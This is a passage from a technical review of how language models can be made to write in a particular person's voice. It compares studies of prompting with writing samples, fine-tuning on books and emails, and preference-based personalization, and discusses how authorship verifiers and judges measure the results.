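*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) applied several of these measures to imitations of about 400 ordinary writers, using news articles, emails from the energy company Enron, Reddit posts and personal blogs. GPT-4.1 summarized the content of each text set aside for the test. The model being tested then received the summary and five randomly chosen texts by the same person, and had to write the piece in that person's style. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each wrote about 40,000 texts.

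Two verification models compared every imitation with the original text. They attributed both to the same author for about 95–97% of news articles and emails, 50–66% of Reddit posts and only 17–21% of blog posts. It would be easy to conclude that models imitate journalists and office workers well. But four of the models also did the task without any samples:

| Genre | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples | Attribution, person's real texts |
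|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94% | 96% | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Email | 85% | 96% | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Reddit | 53% | 61% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 9% | 19% | 20% | 44% | 96% |

The verification figures are averages over those four models. The first two attribution columns are for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Attribution counts as correct if the classifier ranks the person among the five most likely authors.

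A model shown none of a journalist's writing passed as that journalist 94% of the time, so nearly all of the success on news must come from something other than imitation. The most likely explanation is topic, because every imitation retells the original's content, and a verifier trained on journalists with separate beats can learn that a shared subject means a shared author. Bloggers write about many subjects, so a verifier trained on blogs has to rely more on how they write, which makes the blog figures a better guide to voice. On blogs, adding samples to the prompt doubled the success rate, but four in five imitations still failed.

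Email is the most encouraging case. Samples raised attribution from 29% to 60%, while real emails reached only 80%. The samples clearly give the model useful information about the person, although some of it could be names and workplace details.

The results differed most between measures for blogs. Wang and colleagues also built a profile of each author from countable features and checked whether an imitation was closer to its target's profile than to other authors' profiles. In a follow-up with three of the models, 83% of imitated blog posts passed this check, as did 82% of the bloggers' real posts. But the same kind of imitation failed verification four times in five. Models may be able to match a person's rough proportions of punctuation, pronouns and word types without reproducing whatever else the verifier learned to recognize.

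GPTZero, a commercial detector, also classified most imitations as machine-written. It classified over 99% of the real texts as human, but only 54% of Gemini's emails, the best result for any model and genre. For GPT-4o's news, Reddit and blog texts, the rate was below 1%. The researchers suspect that GPTZero is especially good at detecting OpenAI's models, so the difference between models may reflect the detector more than the quality of the imitations.

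Increasing the number of writing samples from two to ten changed attribution, verification, feature matching and detection very little. If models were learning a voice from the samples, the fifth or tenth would probably add something. The result fits better with the idea that the first few samples steer the model toward a general style it already knows, such as casual lowercase writing, and that later ones mostly repeat the instruction.

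The choice of samples mattered more than the number. When all five samples were on the same topic as the new text, attribution fell from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blogs. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples from one topic show less of a person's range. Choosing samples of about the right length raised the share of Reddit imitations that passed GPTZero from 11% to 52%, but lowered the share that matched the author's feature profile from 72% to 57%.

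### Imitations of fifty bloggers

Blogs were the hardest genre, and *PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) examined them more closely. The study used 50 bloggers with at least 200 posts each. Qwen3 32B wrote five posts per blogger under each of four conditions, for a total of 1,000. An earlier paper, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026), reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

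Every prompt contained a neutral summary of a real post. The control condition added nothing else. The few-shot condition added five of the blogger's posts. A third condition added a style profile the model had written after reading up to ten posts. The contrastive condition added the blogger's posts, statistics about their style, and posts by three other people labeled as styles to avoid.

The study scored the results with LUAR, pooling five posts at a time, and with a second language model, GLM-4 32B, as judge. The judge read ten of a blogger's posts and turned them into five yes-or-no questions about style, then checked each generated post against them. In a separate step, it compared the post with a real one and decided whether the same person could have written both. The study also compared function-word frequencies. Real posts went through the same tests, which gives the scores a scale:

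| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR similarity | Style traits matched | Judged to be same author | Function-word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.484 | 38% | 22% | 0.741 |
| Few-shot | 0.508 | 43% | 31% | 0.749 |
| Style profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% | 0.761 |
| Contrastive | 0.494 | 45% | 36% | 0.752 |
| Another blogger's real posts | 0.626 | 39% | 7% | 0.695 |
| The blogger's own other posts | 0.756 | 43% | 30% | 0.742 |

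Measured by LUAR, every imitation was further from its target's writing than a random stranger's writing was. Five samples raised the score by 0.024, but matching the blogger's own posts would have required a gain of 0.27. Each score had a margin of error of about 0.02, so the four conditions can't be told apart with confidence.

The samples and profiles did change how the model wrote for different bloggers, but only within a narrow range of its own. Posts imitating the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.932, compared with 0.858 for posts imitating different bloggers, and LUAR distinguished pairs that shared a target with an AUC of 0.918. Shared subject matter may explain some of this, since each blogger's prompts came from their own posts. When LUAR compared imitations with real posts, its AUC for identifying the right blogger fell to 0.632.

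The judge's results look better, but they show how such a judge can mislead. Posts written from a style profile matched 54% of the traits, well ahead of the other conditions and even ahead of the bloggers themselves, who matched 43%. A method can't really be more like a person than that person is, and Sawant traces the result to circularity. One model reads the blogger's posts and lists salient traits for the writer to follow, then another reads the blogger's posts and lists salient traits to check. Language models tend to pick out similar traits, so the profile gives the writer much of the judge's checklist in advance, and the score measures how well the writer follows a description.

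The traits were also unstable. When the judge drew up a list of five traits three times for each of ten bloggers, two lists for the same blogger shared fewer than two traits on average. The average overlap (shared traits divided by all distinct traits) was 0.22.

The same-author judgments have a different flaw. The judge accepted real posts by other bloggers 7% of the time but accepted the control posts 22% of the time, although the model that wrote them had no information about the target blogger. The judge was instructed to ignore topic, but each control post covered the same subject as a real post by the target, which probably made the judge more likely to accept it. The judge also accepted only 30% of the target's real posts, so the contrastive method's 36% is hard to read as a success.

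Function words failed as a test for another reason. The control posts scored 0.741, almost the same as the blogger's own posts. Text with average grammar is fairly similar to everyone's writing, so a high score on this measure doesn't show that a model has captured a particular person's style.

Any test of imitation gives distorted results if it starts the model off with the target's own words. When the prompt contained the first sentence of the real post, the judge accepted 50% of control posts as the blogger's work, 28 percentage points more than with a summary. The first sentence gave the model some of the author's vocabulary, punctuation and tone. This leak also made few-shot samples appear harmful. Adding them lowered the share of matched traits by 8 points with first sentences but raised it by about 5 points with neutral summaries.

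### Whether the embedding also registers era and genre

The model scored below a random stranger, but the comparison is not entirely fair. All the real posts date from 1999 to 2004, so two bloggers share a platform, its conventions and a period that a model prompted in 2026 does not. The prompt also asked for two or three paragraphs on a topic, whereas one of the real posts was mostly a list of links to the previous year's entries and another quoted a religious poem and added a few notes.

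Other authorship measures are sensitive to such differences. In one study that Wang's survey describes, a classifier's average confidence in the right novelist fell from 0.95 to 0.81 as the gap between texts grew from 1 to 15 years. For product reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.69 when the gap was nine to ten years. Genre matters at least as much as topic. With 21 writers, accuracy was 94% on an unseen topic and 82% on an unseen genre.

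So a person who wrote a post today from one of these summaries might also score below 0.626. The study's most important gap is that it didn't include such writers. Sawant acknowledges that the difference in format may have inflated the result. Sawant also responds to the concern that LUAR merely penalizes machine text, pointing out that it could tell the targets apart within the generated posts and that Qwen's and GLM-4's posts formed separate groups. This shows that LUAR detects more than machine origin, but not how much of the distance to the real posts is due to voice.

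Comparing generated posts with real posts by their target blogger and by other bloggers avoids most of the problem, since both sets of real posts come from the same years and the same kind of site. Averaged over all four conditions, generated posts had a similarity of 0.497 to their target and 0.459 to other bloggers, a difference of 0.038. For real posts, the difference was 0.130. By this measure, the imitations carried a little under a third of the personal signal in real posts, and some of that may come from shared subject matter. This is a smaller failure than being less similar to the target than a stranger's posts are, but the evidence for it is better.

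Era can't explain everything, though. Baumler and colleagues' participants wrote their unaided texts during the same study that produced the AI drafts, and for the same kinds of task, yet LUAR still showed a clear difference between human and machine writing.

### One model's success came from copying

Product reviews allow a tighter comparison, because they have a stable format and researchers can match their length. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers from a pool of 2,144. In each prompt, they gave the model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and asked for a new review in a different product category. In a simple version of the prompt, they asked the model to learn the style. In a more complex version, they listed sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and told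 the model not to copy specific sentences or phrases. Six models wrote 400 reviews each.

The researchers first compared six embeddings on real reviews. A version of LUAR did best, with an AUC of 0.96. Distance (1 minus cosine similarity) averaged 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. A cutoff of 0.265 best separated the two groups, and an imitation counted as a success if its distance was below that.

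Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Gemini's reviews were an average distance of 0.300 from the samples, and Claude's were 0.377, about the same as a stranger's. The other four models' reviews were further away than a stranger's, as in the blog study. The complex prompt made little difference to most models and made Grok clearly worse.

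Gupta and Ishihara then checked the imitations for copied text. Across the real reviewers, they found 58 exact sentence matches between the two halves of each person's reviews. Gemini's reviews contained 743 exact matches with the samples under the simple prompt and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying. Gemini also reused sentences with small changes. One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini repeated the sentence in a review of another product with "the developers" in place of the brand name. Much of Gemini's lead therefore came from copying sentences, which an embedding can't distinguish from imitation.

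Copying can be appropriate in this setting because people repeat themselves, and stock phrases are part of a voice. A user would probably welcome their usual sign-off in a new email, but not a complaint about a fitness tracker in a review of something else. On a scale of phrase overlap from 0 to 1, the real reviewers scored 0.33 between the two halves of their own work. Gemini scored above 0.9, but most of the models reused less of the person's phrasing than the person did, with GPT-5.2 scoring about 0.15. A ban on copying can widen this gap. It cut GPT-5.2 Pro's overlap from 0.29 to 0.10.

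These success rates probably overstate the models' ability, because the 100 reviewers were the most consistent in the pool. Five of the six models matched a person's style significantly better when that person's samples resembled one another. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini and about 0.37 to 0.51 for the other four. How much a reviewer's style differed from other people's had no reliable effect. Someone who writes differently to a friend and to a professor would presumably be harder to imitate than these reviewers.

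*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reached a similar result with GPT-4o, which had to rewrite one fixed source text in each person's style and was tested with established verification methods. Gupta and Ishihara also cite a study that found the opposite, in which open models fooled verifiers in up to 78% of attempts. Those attempts used strategies designed to defeat the verifier. Because a particular measure can be beaten deliberately, there is a further reason not to equate a good score with a convincing voice.

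### Models released since

Gupta and Ishihara tested models available in December 2025 and January 2026, and call their results a snapshot. Much stronger models have appeared since. The best recent evidence is about how well models recognize an author, rather than how well they imitate one. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without providing writing samples or a list of candidates.

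Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. A model that can do this has learned many individuals' writing styles in detail. In principle, it could also imitate them, but the study tested only whether it could recognize a voice, which is a different skill from writing in one.

Its results also suggest that this knowledge won't help most users. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 92% of the stories by writers it rated as well known to it, and none of the 91 by unknown authors. When a person has published little, the model still has only the samples in the prompt to work from.

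Default voices remain easy to identify as well. Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nobody had asked those models to imitate a particular person, so the result doesn't measure how well samples can suppress the default, but it does show that stronger models haven't drifted toward a neutral style that would be easier to overwrite. It is still unknown whether they imitate a private individual better than the models of early 2026 did.

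### What prompting changes and what it leaves in place

Samples change the prompt x in π(y|x) but not the policy π, so a tuned model keeps everything it has learned about what a good email or post looks like. As one would expect, samples reliably change features that are easy to describe or count, such as formality, punctuation and sentence length, and they make the output differ from one user to the next. They do much less to change the habits that identify a text as machine-written, and adding more samples soon stops helping.

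Sawant also concludes that the model's signature is built into its architecture and that prompts can't mask it. The experiment is too limited to support this. It used two models of about 32 billion parameters, compressed to run on a laptop chip, and compared neither architectures nor ways of changing the weights. In the smaller test with GLM-4, scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.576, a much wider spread than Qwen's, so the effect of prompting seems to vary a lot between models.

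The case for prompting is strong and mostly practical. It takes one request and no training run, and it works with commercial models whose weights the user can't change. The user can swap in different samples for a different audience, or remove them to get the ordinary model back. Wang and colleagues studied prompting rather than fine-tuning because people seldom have enough writing to train on and because a separate model for each user is expensive, although LoRA adapters reduce that expense. The drawback is that every request has to include the samples again, which in Gupta and Ishihara's setup added about 2,100 words.

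For many purposes, a prompted draft that the user then edits may be good enough. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study were content with AI drafts that had started without samples of their writing. Their editing also brought the texts measurably closer to their own style, and closer to it than to other people's.

By LUAR's measure, drafts that the user edited still have much of the model's default voice. For training a model away from that voice, a few texts the user wrote from scratch are probably more useful than the same number of edited drafts.

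## How much data fine-tuning and preference training need from one person

Training changes the model, so it can remove habits that remain when the prompt only includes writing samples. But it requires more from the user. SFT needs texts, preference training needs judgments between drafts, and the two run short of data for different reasons.

### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

A training set for one person is a list of prompts x, each paired with the text y that the person wrote for it. SFT adjusts the weights to minimize the following loss, which Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, writes out for a system that trains a separate adapter for each user:

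$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the text, and y with the subscript <t is everything before it. For each text, the inner sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly that text. The loss falls as this probability rises, and it reaches zero only when the model would reproduce every training text word for word.

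The SFT loss has no term for voice. Suppose a user's email began "ok so the printer is dead again", but could just as easily have begun "right, printer's dead again". The loss does not reward the second opening, and since probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of the first leaves less for all the others combined. SFT carries over to new texts only because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that makes one lowercase opening more likely tends to make others more likely too. SFT also has no rejected output to make less likely, so a stock greeting becomes rarer only because something else has become more common.

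A model can reach a very low loss on a handful of texts by memorizing them. Four emails of 200 tokens each contain 800 tokens, and a rank-16 LoRA adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has more than 160 trainable parameters for each token. Early in training, learning a habit that all four emails share is an efficient way to lower the loss, because it improves the predictions for every email. Later passes increasingly lower the loss by fitting details specific to each email, such as names and dates. Stopping early helps, but someone with only four emails can hardly spare one to check when to stop.

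A small set also makes it hard to separate a person's writing habits from the subjects they write about. If three of the four emails mention the same project, the data doesn't show whether the project's name is part of the person's voice or just a topic. *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2024) treats this as one of two main challenges, along with keeping the model able to follow instructions after training on unstructured text.

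People who think SFT needs little data often cite *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which turned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model into a capable assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers and no preference training. InstructGPT had used more than 12 times as many for SFT alone. But the 1,000 answers came from many writers, and the researchers favored the consistent style of a helpful assistant. Explanatory prose of that kind is common in pretraining text, so *LIMA* shows how little data it takes to bring out a style that a model has already learned well. Training a model to write in a private person's voice may take more.

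### Fine-tuning on an author's complete works

SFT on enough text can teach a model to imitate a literary voice better than trained human writers can. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared language models with 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The human writers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all worked from the same prompts, each containing 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate.

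For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also bought the complete works as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. They kept the passage they planned to use in the test out of the training data. Each copy generated one passage for the test.

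The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgments, and the writers never judged their own work. To judge stylistic fidelity, participants also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that better captured its style and voice. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage.

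| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompting | Odds ratio, fine-tuning | Predicted share choosing AI after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, stylistic fidelity | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained readers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, stylistic fidelity | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that readers chose the AI passages more often than the human ones. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Each is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing AI. The ratio of 8.16 therefore means that trained readers chose AI 74% of the time, or a little under three times as often as the human passages rather than eight times. The ratio of 0.16 means that they chose the prompted models' passages about 29% of the time.

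Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyze the same contest with a smaller group of general readers, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. They report that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was only prompted, but preferred AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures probably differ from the other paper's because the two papers aggregate the judgments differently. The reasons readers gave are a useful guide to whose verdict on voice to trust. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, syntax and imagery. General readers also agreed with one another much less on both questions.

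Fine-tuning added the author's voice and removed the model's default one. Pangram, the AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Prompting produced much smaller changes in the imitation studies of ordinary writers.

Some features of the test favored the models. GPT-4o corrected the fine-tuned models' grammar and awkward phrasing, and the researchers drew a new sample when a passage copied the author's text or left out part of the content. Because the test compared the models with other imitators, beating a skilled pastiche of Atwood doesn't show that they can pass for her. The prompting results also cover 50 authors and three models, while the fine-tuning results cover 30 authors and one model. This difference can't explain much of the reversal, because when the researchers compared the two conditions author by author, the AI's share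 of fidelity judgments rose with fine-tuning for 29 of the 30 authors, with a median gain of 34 percentage points.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. At the quoted prices of $25 per million training tokens and $3 for the generated text, the median cost corresponds to about 3 million training tokens, probably counting repeated passes over the same books.

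Preference for the AI passages did not rise with the size of the author's corpus, which ranged from two books (Tony Tulathimutte) to 22 (Haruki Murakami). Books in the study typically ran to 50,000 to 80,000 words, so two of them contain about as much text as 1,000 to 1,600 emails of 100 words. The flat trend suggests that the benefit of more text levels off somewhere below two books, but the study included no smaller corpora that could show where.

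These authors are also famous, and every training prompt named the author. GPT-4o's original training data probably included some of their work and a good deal of writing about it, so fine-tuning may have strengthened voices that the model could already partly imitate. Naming an unpublished person in the prompt would not give the model this advantage.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary people's writing

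Email offers a better guide to what a private user could achieve. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The study used sent mail from nine people, four from Enron and five volunteers, with 150 to 742 emails each. Sent emails don't come with prompts, so a language model first read each one and wrote an instruction that could have produced it, such as a request to set up a meeting with Joanne on Wednesday. SFT then trained the model to write the original email from that instruction. Training usually took less than an hour.

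To find out how few emails would be enough, the researchers trained models for seven of the people on 25 to 150 emails and compared them with models trained on each person's full set. They used two automatic scores: BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a generated email shares with the real one, and MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of generated texts with that of real ones. With 25 emails, BLEU was at 90% of its full-set level and MAUVE at about 85%. BLEU reached its full-set level at around 75 to 100 emails, and MAUVE reached its own only with more emails.

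MAUVE is a better measure of voice here than BLEU. Models trained on different people all had about the same BLEU score on any given person's emails, so BLEU mainly reflects content that the instruction supplies. On MAUVE, each model scored between 0.6 and 1.0 against its own user's emails and close to 0 against everyone else's, though fixed features such as signatures could account for part of that gap. MAUVE was still rising after BLEU had levelled off.

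People who knew the users also judged the results. They read emails one at a time and marked each as credible or as probably written by a bot:

| Source of the email | Marked as suspicious |
|---|---|
| The user | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Model trained on 80% of the user's emails | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Model trained on 75 emails | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The results for the model tuned on 75 emails and for the user's own writing differ by only two emails, so the test is too small to show whether there is a real gap. The difference from the untuned model is harder to attribute to chance. However, an email can sound human without sounding like a particular person.

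A second test addressed this by having judges match emails to four sources: models trained on two people they knew, a model trained on an Enron employee they didn't know, and an untuned Llama that could look up the user's past emails. The judges correctly attributed about 64% of the emails from the models of the two people they knew, which Nicolicioiu and colleagues compare with 25% for random guessing. That baseline is too low because the judges usually recognized the Enron model and the untuned Llama. For many emails, they were therefore choosing between the two people they knew, and guessing would be right half the time. Most of their mistakes were confusing those two. The three trials also varied widely, from about 77% correct to about 50%. Overall, the test provides modest evidence of a personal voice.

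Chakravorty's results are less encouraging, although the training set was larger, with 414 paragraphs from scientific papers that one researcher had written or co-written. Three small models paraphrased every paragraph into machine prose, and an adapter learned to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. Chakravorty tested it on 73 other paragraphs. A classifier trained to distinguish the researcher's paragraphs from machine paraphrases gave the adapter's rewrites a 0.51 to 0.53 probability of being the researcher's. Countable features such as sentence length and comma use barely moved toward the researcher's averages. Yet five language models rated the rewrites 22% less AI-like than the paraphrases.

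The adapter had mainly learned to remove signs of machine editing. This may be because co-authored scientific prose leaves little room for a personal voice and each paraphrase imposes its own sentence structure on the rewrite. A few hundred texts don't guarantee success, and 75 emails may be more useful than 400 paragraphs if they show more of how the person writes.

When one person has only a few texts, training on other people's writing can partly compensate. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network that reads three abstracts by a scientist and outputs a LoRA adapter for that scientist in a single step. New authors need no further training, but the network first had to learn from 826 papers by 203 other authors. An ordinary adapter trained on all the authors together, with three sample abstracts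 in each prompt, captured most of the measurable style. A classifier matched its abstracts to the right author 49.8% of the time, compared with 53.2% for real abstracts. But its prose was less fluent, and Popp and colleagues conclude that the predicted adapters offer the best balance of style and quality. The classifier was also right 31.0% of the time on abstracts that a model wrote without any information about the author, presumably because scientists keep writing about the same topics. Style could therefore account for only about 22 percentage points of the score on real abstracts.

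### How much a comparison conveys

Preference training asks the user to choose between drafts, which seems easier than writing. Each choice has only two possible outcomes, so it conveys at most one bit of information. The exact amount depends on how predictable the choice was. If a model already expects the first draft to win with probability p, the answer conveys on average:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

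One comparison between two responses conveys an average of 1 bit if the person is equally likely to choose either, 0.47 bits if they have a 90% chance of choosing one of them, and 0.08 bits if that chance is 99%. Five hundred comparisons therefore convey at most 500 bits, and fewer if many of the answers are obvious.

Every token in a text conveys information. A token to which the model gave a probability of one in four conveys 2 bits, so a 200-token email conveys 400 bits if it averages 2 bits per token. A comparison conveys at most one bit, so 500 comparisons convey at most 500. Most of the email's bits concern its subject matter, but if only a tenth concern style, the email still conveys as much about style as 40 perfectly chosen comparisons. Comparisons also take time to make. Judging 500 pairs of 100-word drafts means reading 100,000 words, about the length of a novel.

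Even with the one-bit limit, 30 ideal questions would be enough to identify a voice that consisted of 30 independent yes-or-no habits. Pairs of real drafts are less informative because the two drafts usually differ in many ways at once, and the user's choice doesn't show which difference decided it. A user who picks the shorter, blunter and less punctuated draft may have cared about only one of these things, and finding out which takes many more pairs.

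### Whether the voice appears among the drafts

A more serious problem is that users can only choose among drafts that the model has produced. If a fraction q of its outputs is in the user's voice, the probability that n independent samples contain at least one such output is:

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

In one of their tests, Shaikh and colleagues compared four demonstrations with 500 preference pairs. A user judging that many pairs would have to evaluate 1,000 samples.

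| Outputs in the user's voice | Chance that 500 pairs include one | Pairs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 150,000 |

If the voice appears once in 100,000 samples, the user has a 99% chance of going through all 500 pairs without seeing a draft that sounds right. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a chat model happens to write like a given private person.

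The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that a draft must have the whole voice to be useful. Suppose a voice has five independent habits, each of which appears in 10% of the model's drafts. All five appear together in one draft in 100,000. But for any one habit, 18% of pairs contain one draft with it and one without, so about 90 of 500 pairs differ in that habit. A reward model could learn to score each habit separately and add the scores. If training then raised each habit to 50%, about 3% of new drafts would have all five, and another 1,000 samples would contain around 31 of them. Collecting pairs on-policy, from the current model, can therefore reach a voice that the original model almost never produced.

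Preference training on a model's own drafts can only reinforce habits that already appear in some of them. Chat models use lowercase openings and short sentences often enough for a user to reward them. But a model that tends to call acting "top-notch" may never produce a subject line such as "WTF even happens in Tenet?" in any practical number of samples, so the user can't reward it. The method is therefore best suited to adjusting common features and weakest at teaching the unusual phrases by which friends recognize someone. On-policy collection also requires the user to judge more drafts after every round.

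### Reward models that borrow from other users

Fitting a reward model to one user from nothing wastes what other people's judgments show about how tastes vary. Several methods divide the job in two. Many users' comparisons teach a reward model a small set of features, and a new user's comparisons only have to show how much that user cares about each one. If the features of an output are the vector f(x, y), and user u has the weights w_u, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes:

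$$P_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(w_u \cdot [\,f(x,y_1) - f(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

This adds a term for the judge to a formula that had none. Suppose a user gives warmth a weight of 0.5 and brevity a weight of 1. One draft scores 1 point higher than another on warmth but 2 points lower on brevity. Its advantage is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1.5, so this user would choose it about 18% of the time. A user who gives warmth a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 0.5 would choose it about 73% of the time.

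*LoRe* (2025), one such method, borrows the idea from systems that predict what people will like from a few ratings each. According to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), *LoRe* starts with an existing reward model that represents each answer as a long vector. It learns a few directions in that space that all users share, and for a new user it fits only the weights on those directions, so a handful of numbers describe a taste that could have required thousands. Other methods treat the user's taste as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model estimates from evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), for example, sets aside a reference set of each user's comparisons, infers the user's preferences from it, and conditions the reward on the result.

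A new user can provide less data only because other users have already provided theirs. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) assumes a dataset in which several users judged each prompt and every judgment is linked to the user who made it, so anonymous votes can't be used.

Once that data exists, a new user needs to provide little. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports adapting its reward model to an unknown user with a few dozen ranked pairs. This is plausible because setting five weights to one of 16 levels each takes 20 bits, which a few dozen reasonably informative comparisons can supply.

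The features limit which preferences those pairs can capture. They come from the ways earlier users disagreed about chatbot answers, which probably include length, warmth and formality. If no feature detects a person's habit of ending emails mid-joke, no setting of the weights will reward it. Estimating which answers someone prefers also differs from learning how they write, since many people enjoy prose unlike their own.

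Even a perfect personal reward model can only score drafts that a language model has written. The simplest way to use it is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N drafts and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. If one draft in 1,000 is in the user's voice, a set of 20 drafts will include one only about 2% of the time. Training the language model against the reward can do better than best-of-N sampling, but it has to start from the same rare samples.

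A developer can also prepare several styles in advance, without asking the new user for any data. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained separate adapters for styles such as warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. For these four, they used 6,400 user requests and feedback from another language model. A small classifier then picks an adapter, or a blend of two, from the wording of the user's request. Language models judged the answers a better fit than those from a model prompted with a description of the style. This approach is useful to people with little data, but it offers everyone the same few styles.

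### Choosing from a fixed pool with a few questions

Comparisons work best when a few bits of information are enough to complete the task. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that does not change the model's weights. For each question, the model first writes a fixed pool of 20 answers, half sampled freely and half aimed at different interests a user might have. Identifying one answer out of 20 takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so five perfect comparisons would be enough in principle.

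UserAlign represents each answer as a vector and the user's taste as an unknown set of weights, and then repeats four steps:

1. It estimates the weights from the choices so far and finds the answer that scores highest under them.
2. It looks for the rival that could beat this answer by the most under any weights that are still possible.
3. If no rival could win by more than a set margin, it stops and returns the answer.
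4. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose between the two and rules out all weights that contradict the choice.

UserAlign gets much of its speed from treating every choice as reliable. Standard methods allow for the chance that any answer was a mistake, so they rule out possibilities more slowly. The researchers defend UserAlign's assumption for short sessions on a single task, where people tend to know what they want, but a careless click can still eliminate the best answer.

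The UserAlign study recruited 960 people online and used requests for food advice and for images. Among participants who followed their own tastes on food, the answer UserAlign selected beat the model's standard answer 79.2% of the time after five comparisons and 85.8% after ten. A random answer from the pool won only 43.8% of the time, so the gain came from the selection and not from the pool. Asking about random pairs instead gave win rates of 73.3% after five comparisons and 76.7% after ten. For images, with a pool of 40, UserAlign reached 82.4% after 20 comparisons and random pairs reached 79.2%. That difference is within the margin of error.

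These results are impressive for five or ten clicks, but they concern what people want to eat or look at. In the text tests, UserAlign used a general-purpose sentence embedding to compare answers, which probably captures meaning better than style. An authorship embedding could replace it, since the method accepts any set of features. The fixed pool is a harder problem to solve, because if none of the 20 drafts sounds like the user, UserAlign can't choose one that does. It also starts from nothing on each question, so someone who writes 20 emails a week would make 100 comparisons every week, at five per email.

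The routes differ as much in what must already exist as in what they ask of the user:

| Route | What the user supplies | How much | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on books (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Complete published works | 2 to 22 books | A strong model open to fine-tuning, and a model to describe each excerpt |
| SFT on email (Nicolicioiu and colleagues) | Sent emails | About 75 for credible emails; 25 gave partial results | An open model, and a model to write an instruction for each email |
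| Predicted adapter (Popp and colleagues) | Texts in one genre | 3 abstracts | A network trained on 203 other authors in that genre |
| Preference training for one user | Choices between drafts | Hundreds to many thousands, depending on how rare the voice is | A model that already shows the user's habits in some drafts |
| Shared reward features (*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*) | Choices between answers | A few dozen | Judgments from many identifiable users, and a model that can write suitable drafts |
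| Ready-made style adapters (Shen and colleagues) | A request that hints at the wanted style | Nothing extra | A trained adapter for each style, and a classifier to choose among them |
| UserAlign (Pădurean and colleagues) | Choices between answers | 5 to 10 for each new question | A pool of 20 answers that includes a suitable one |

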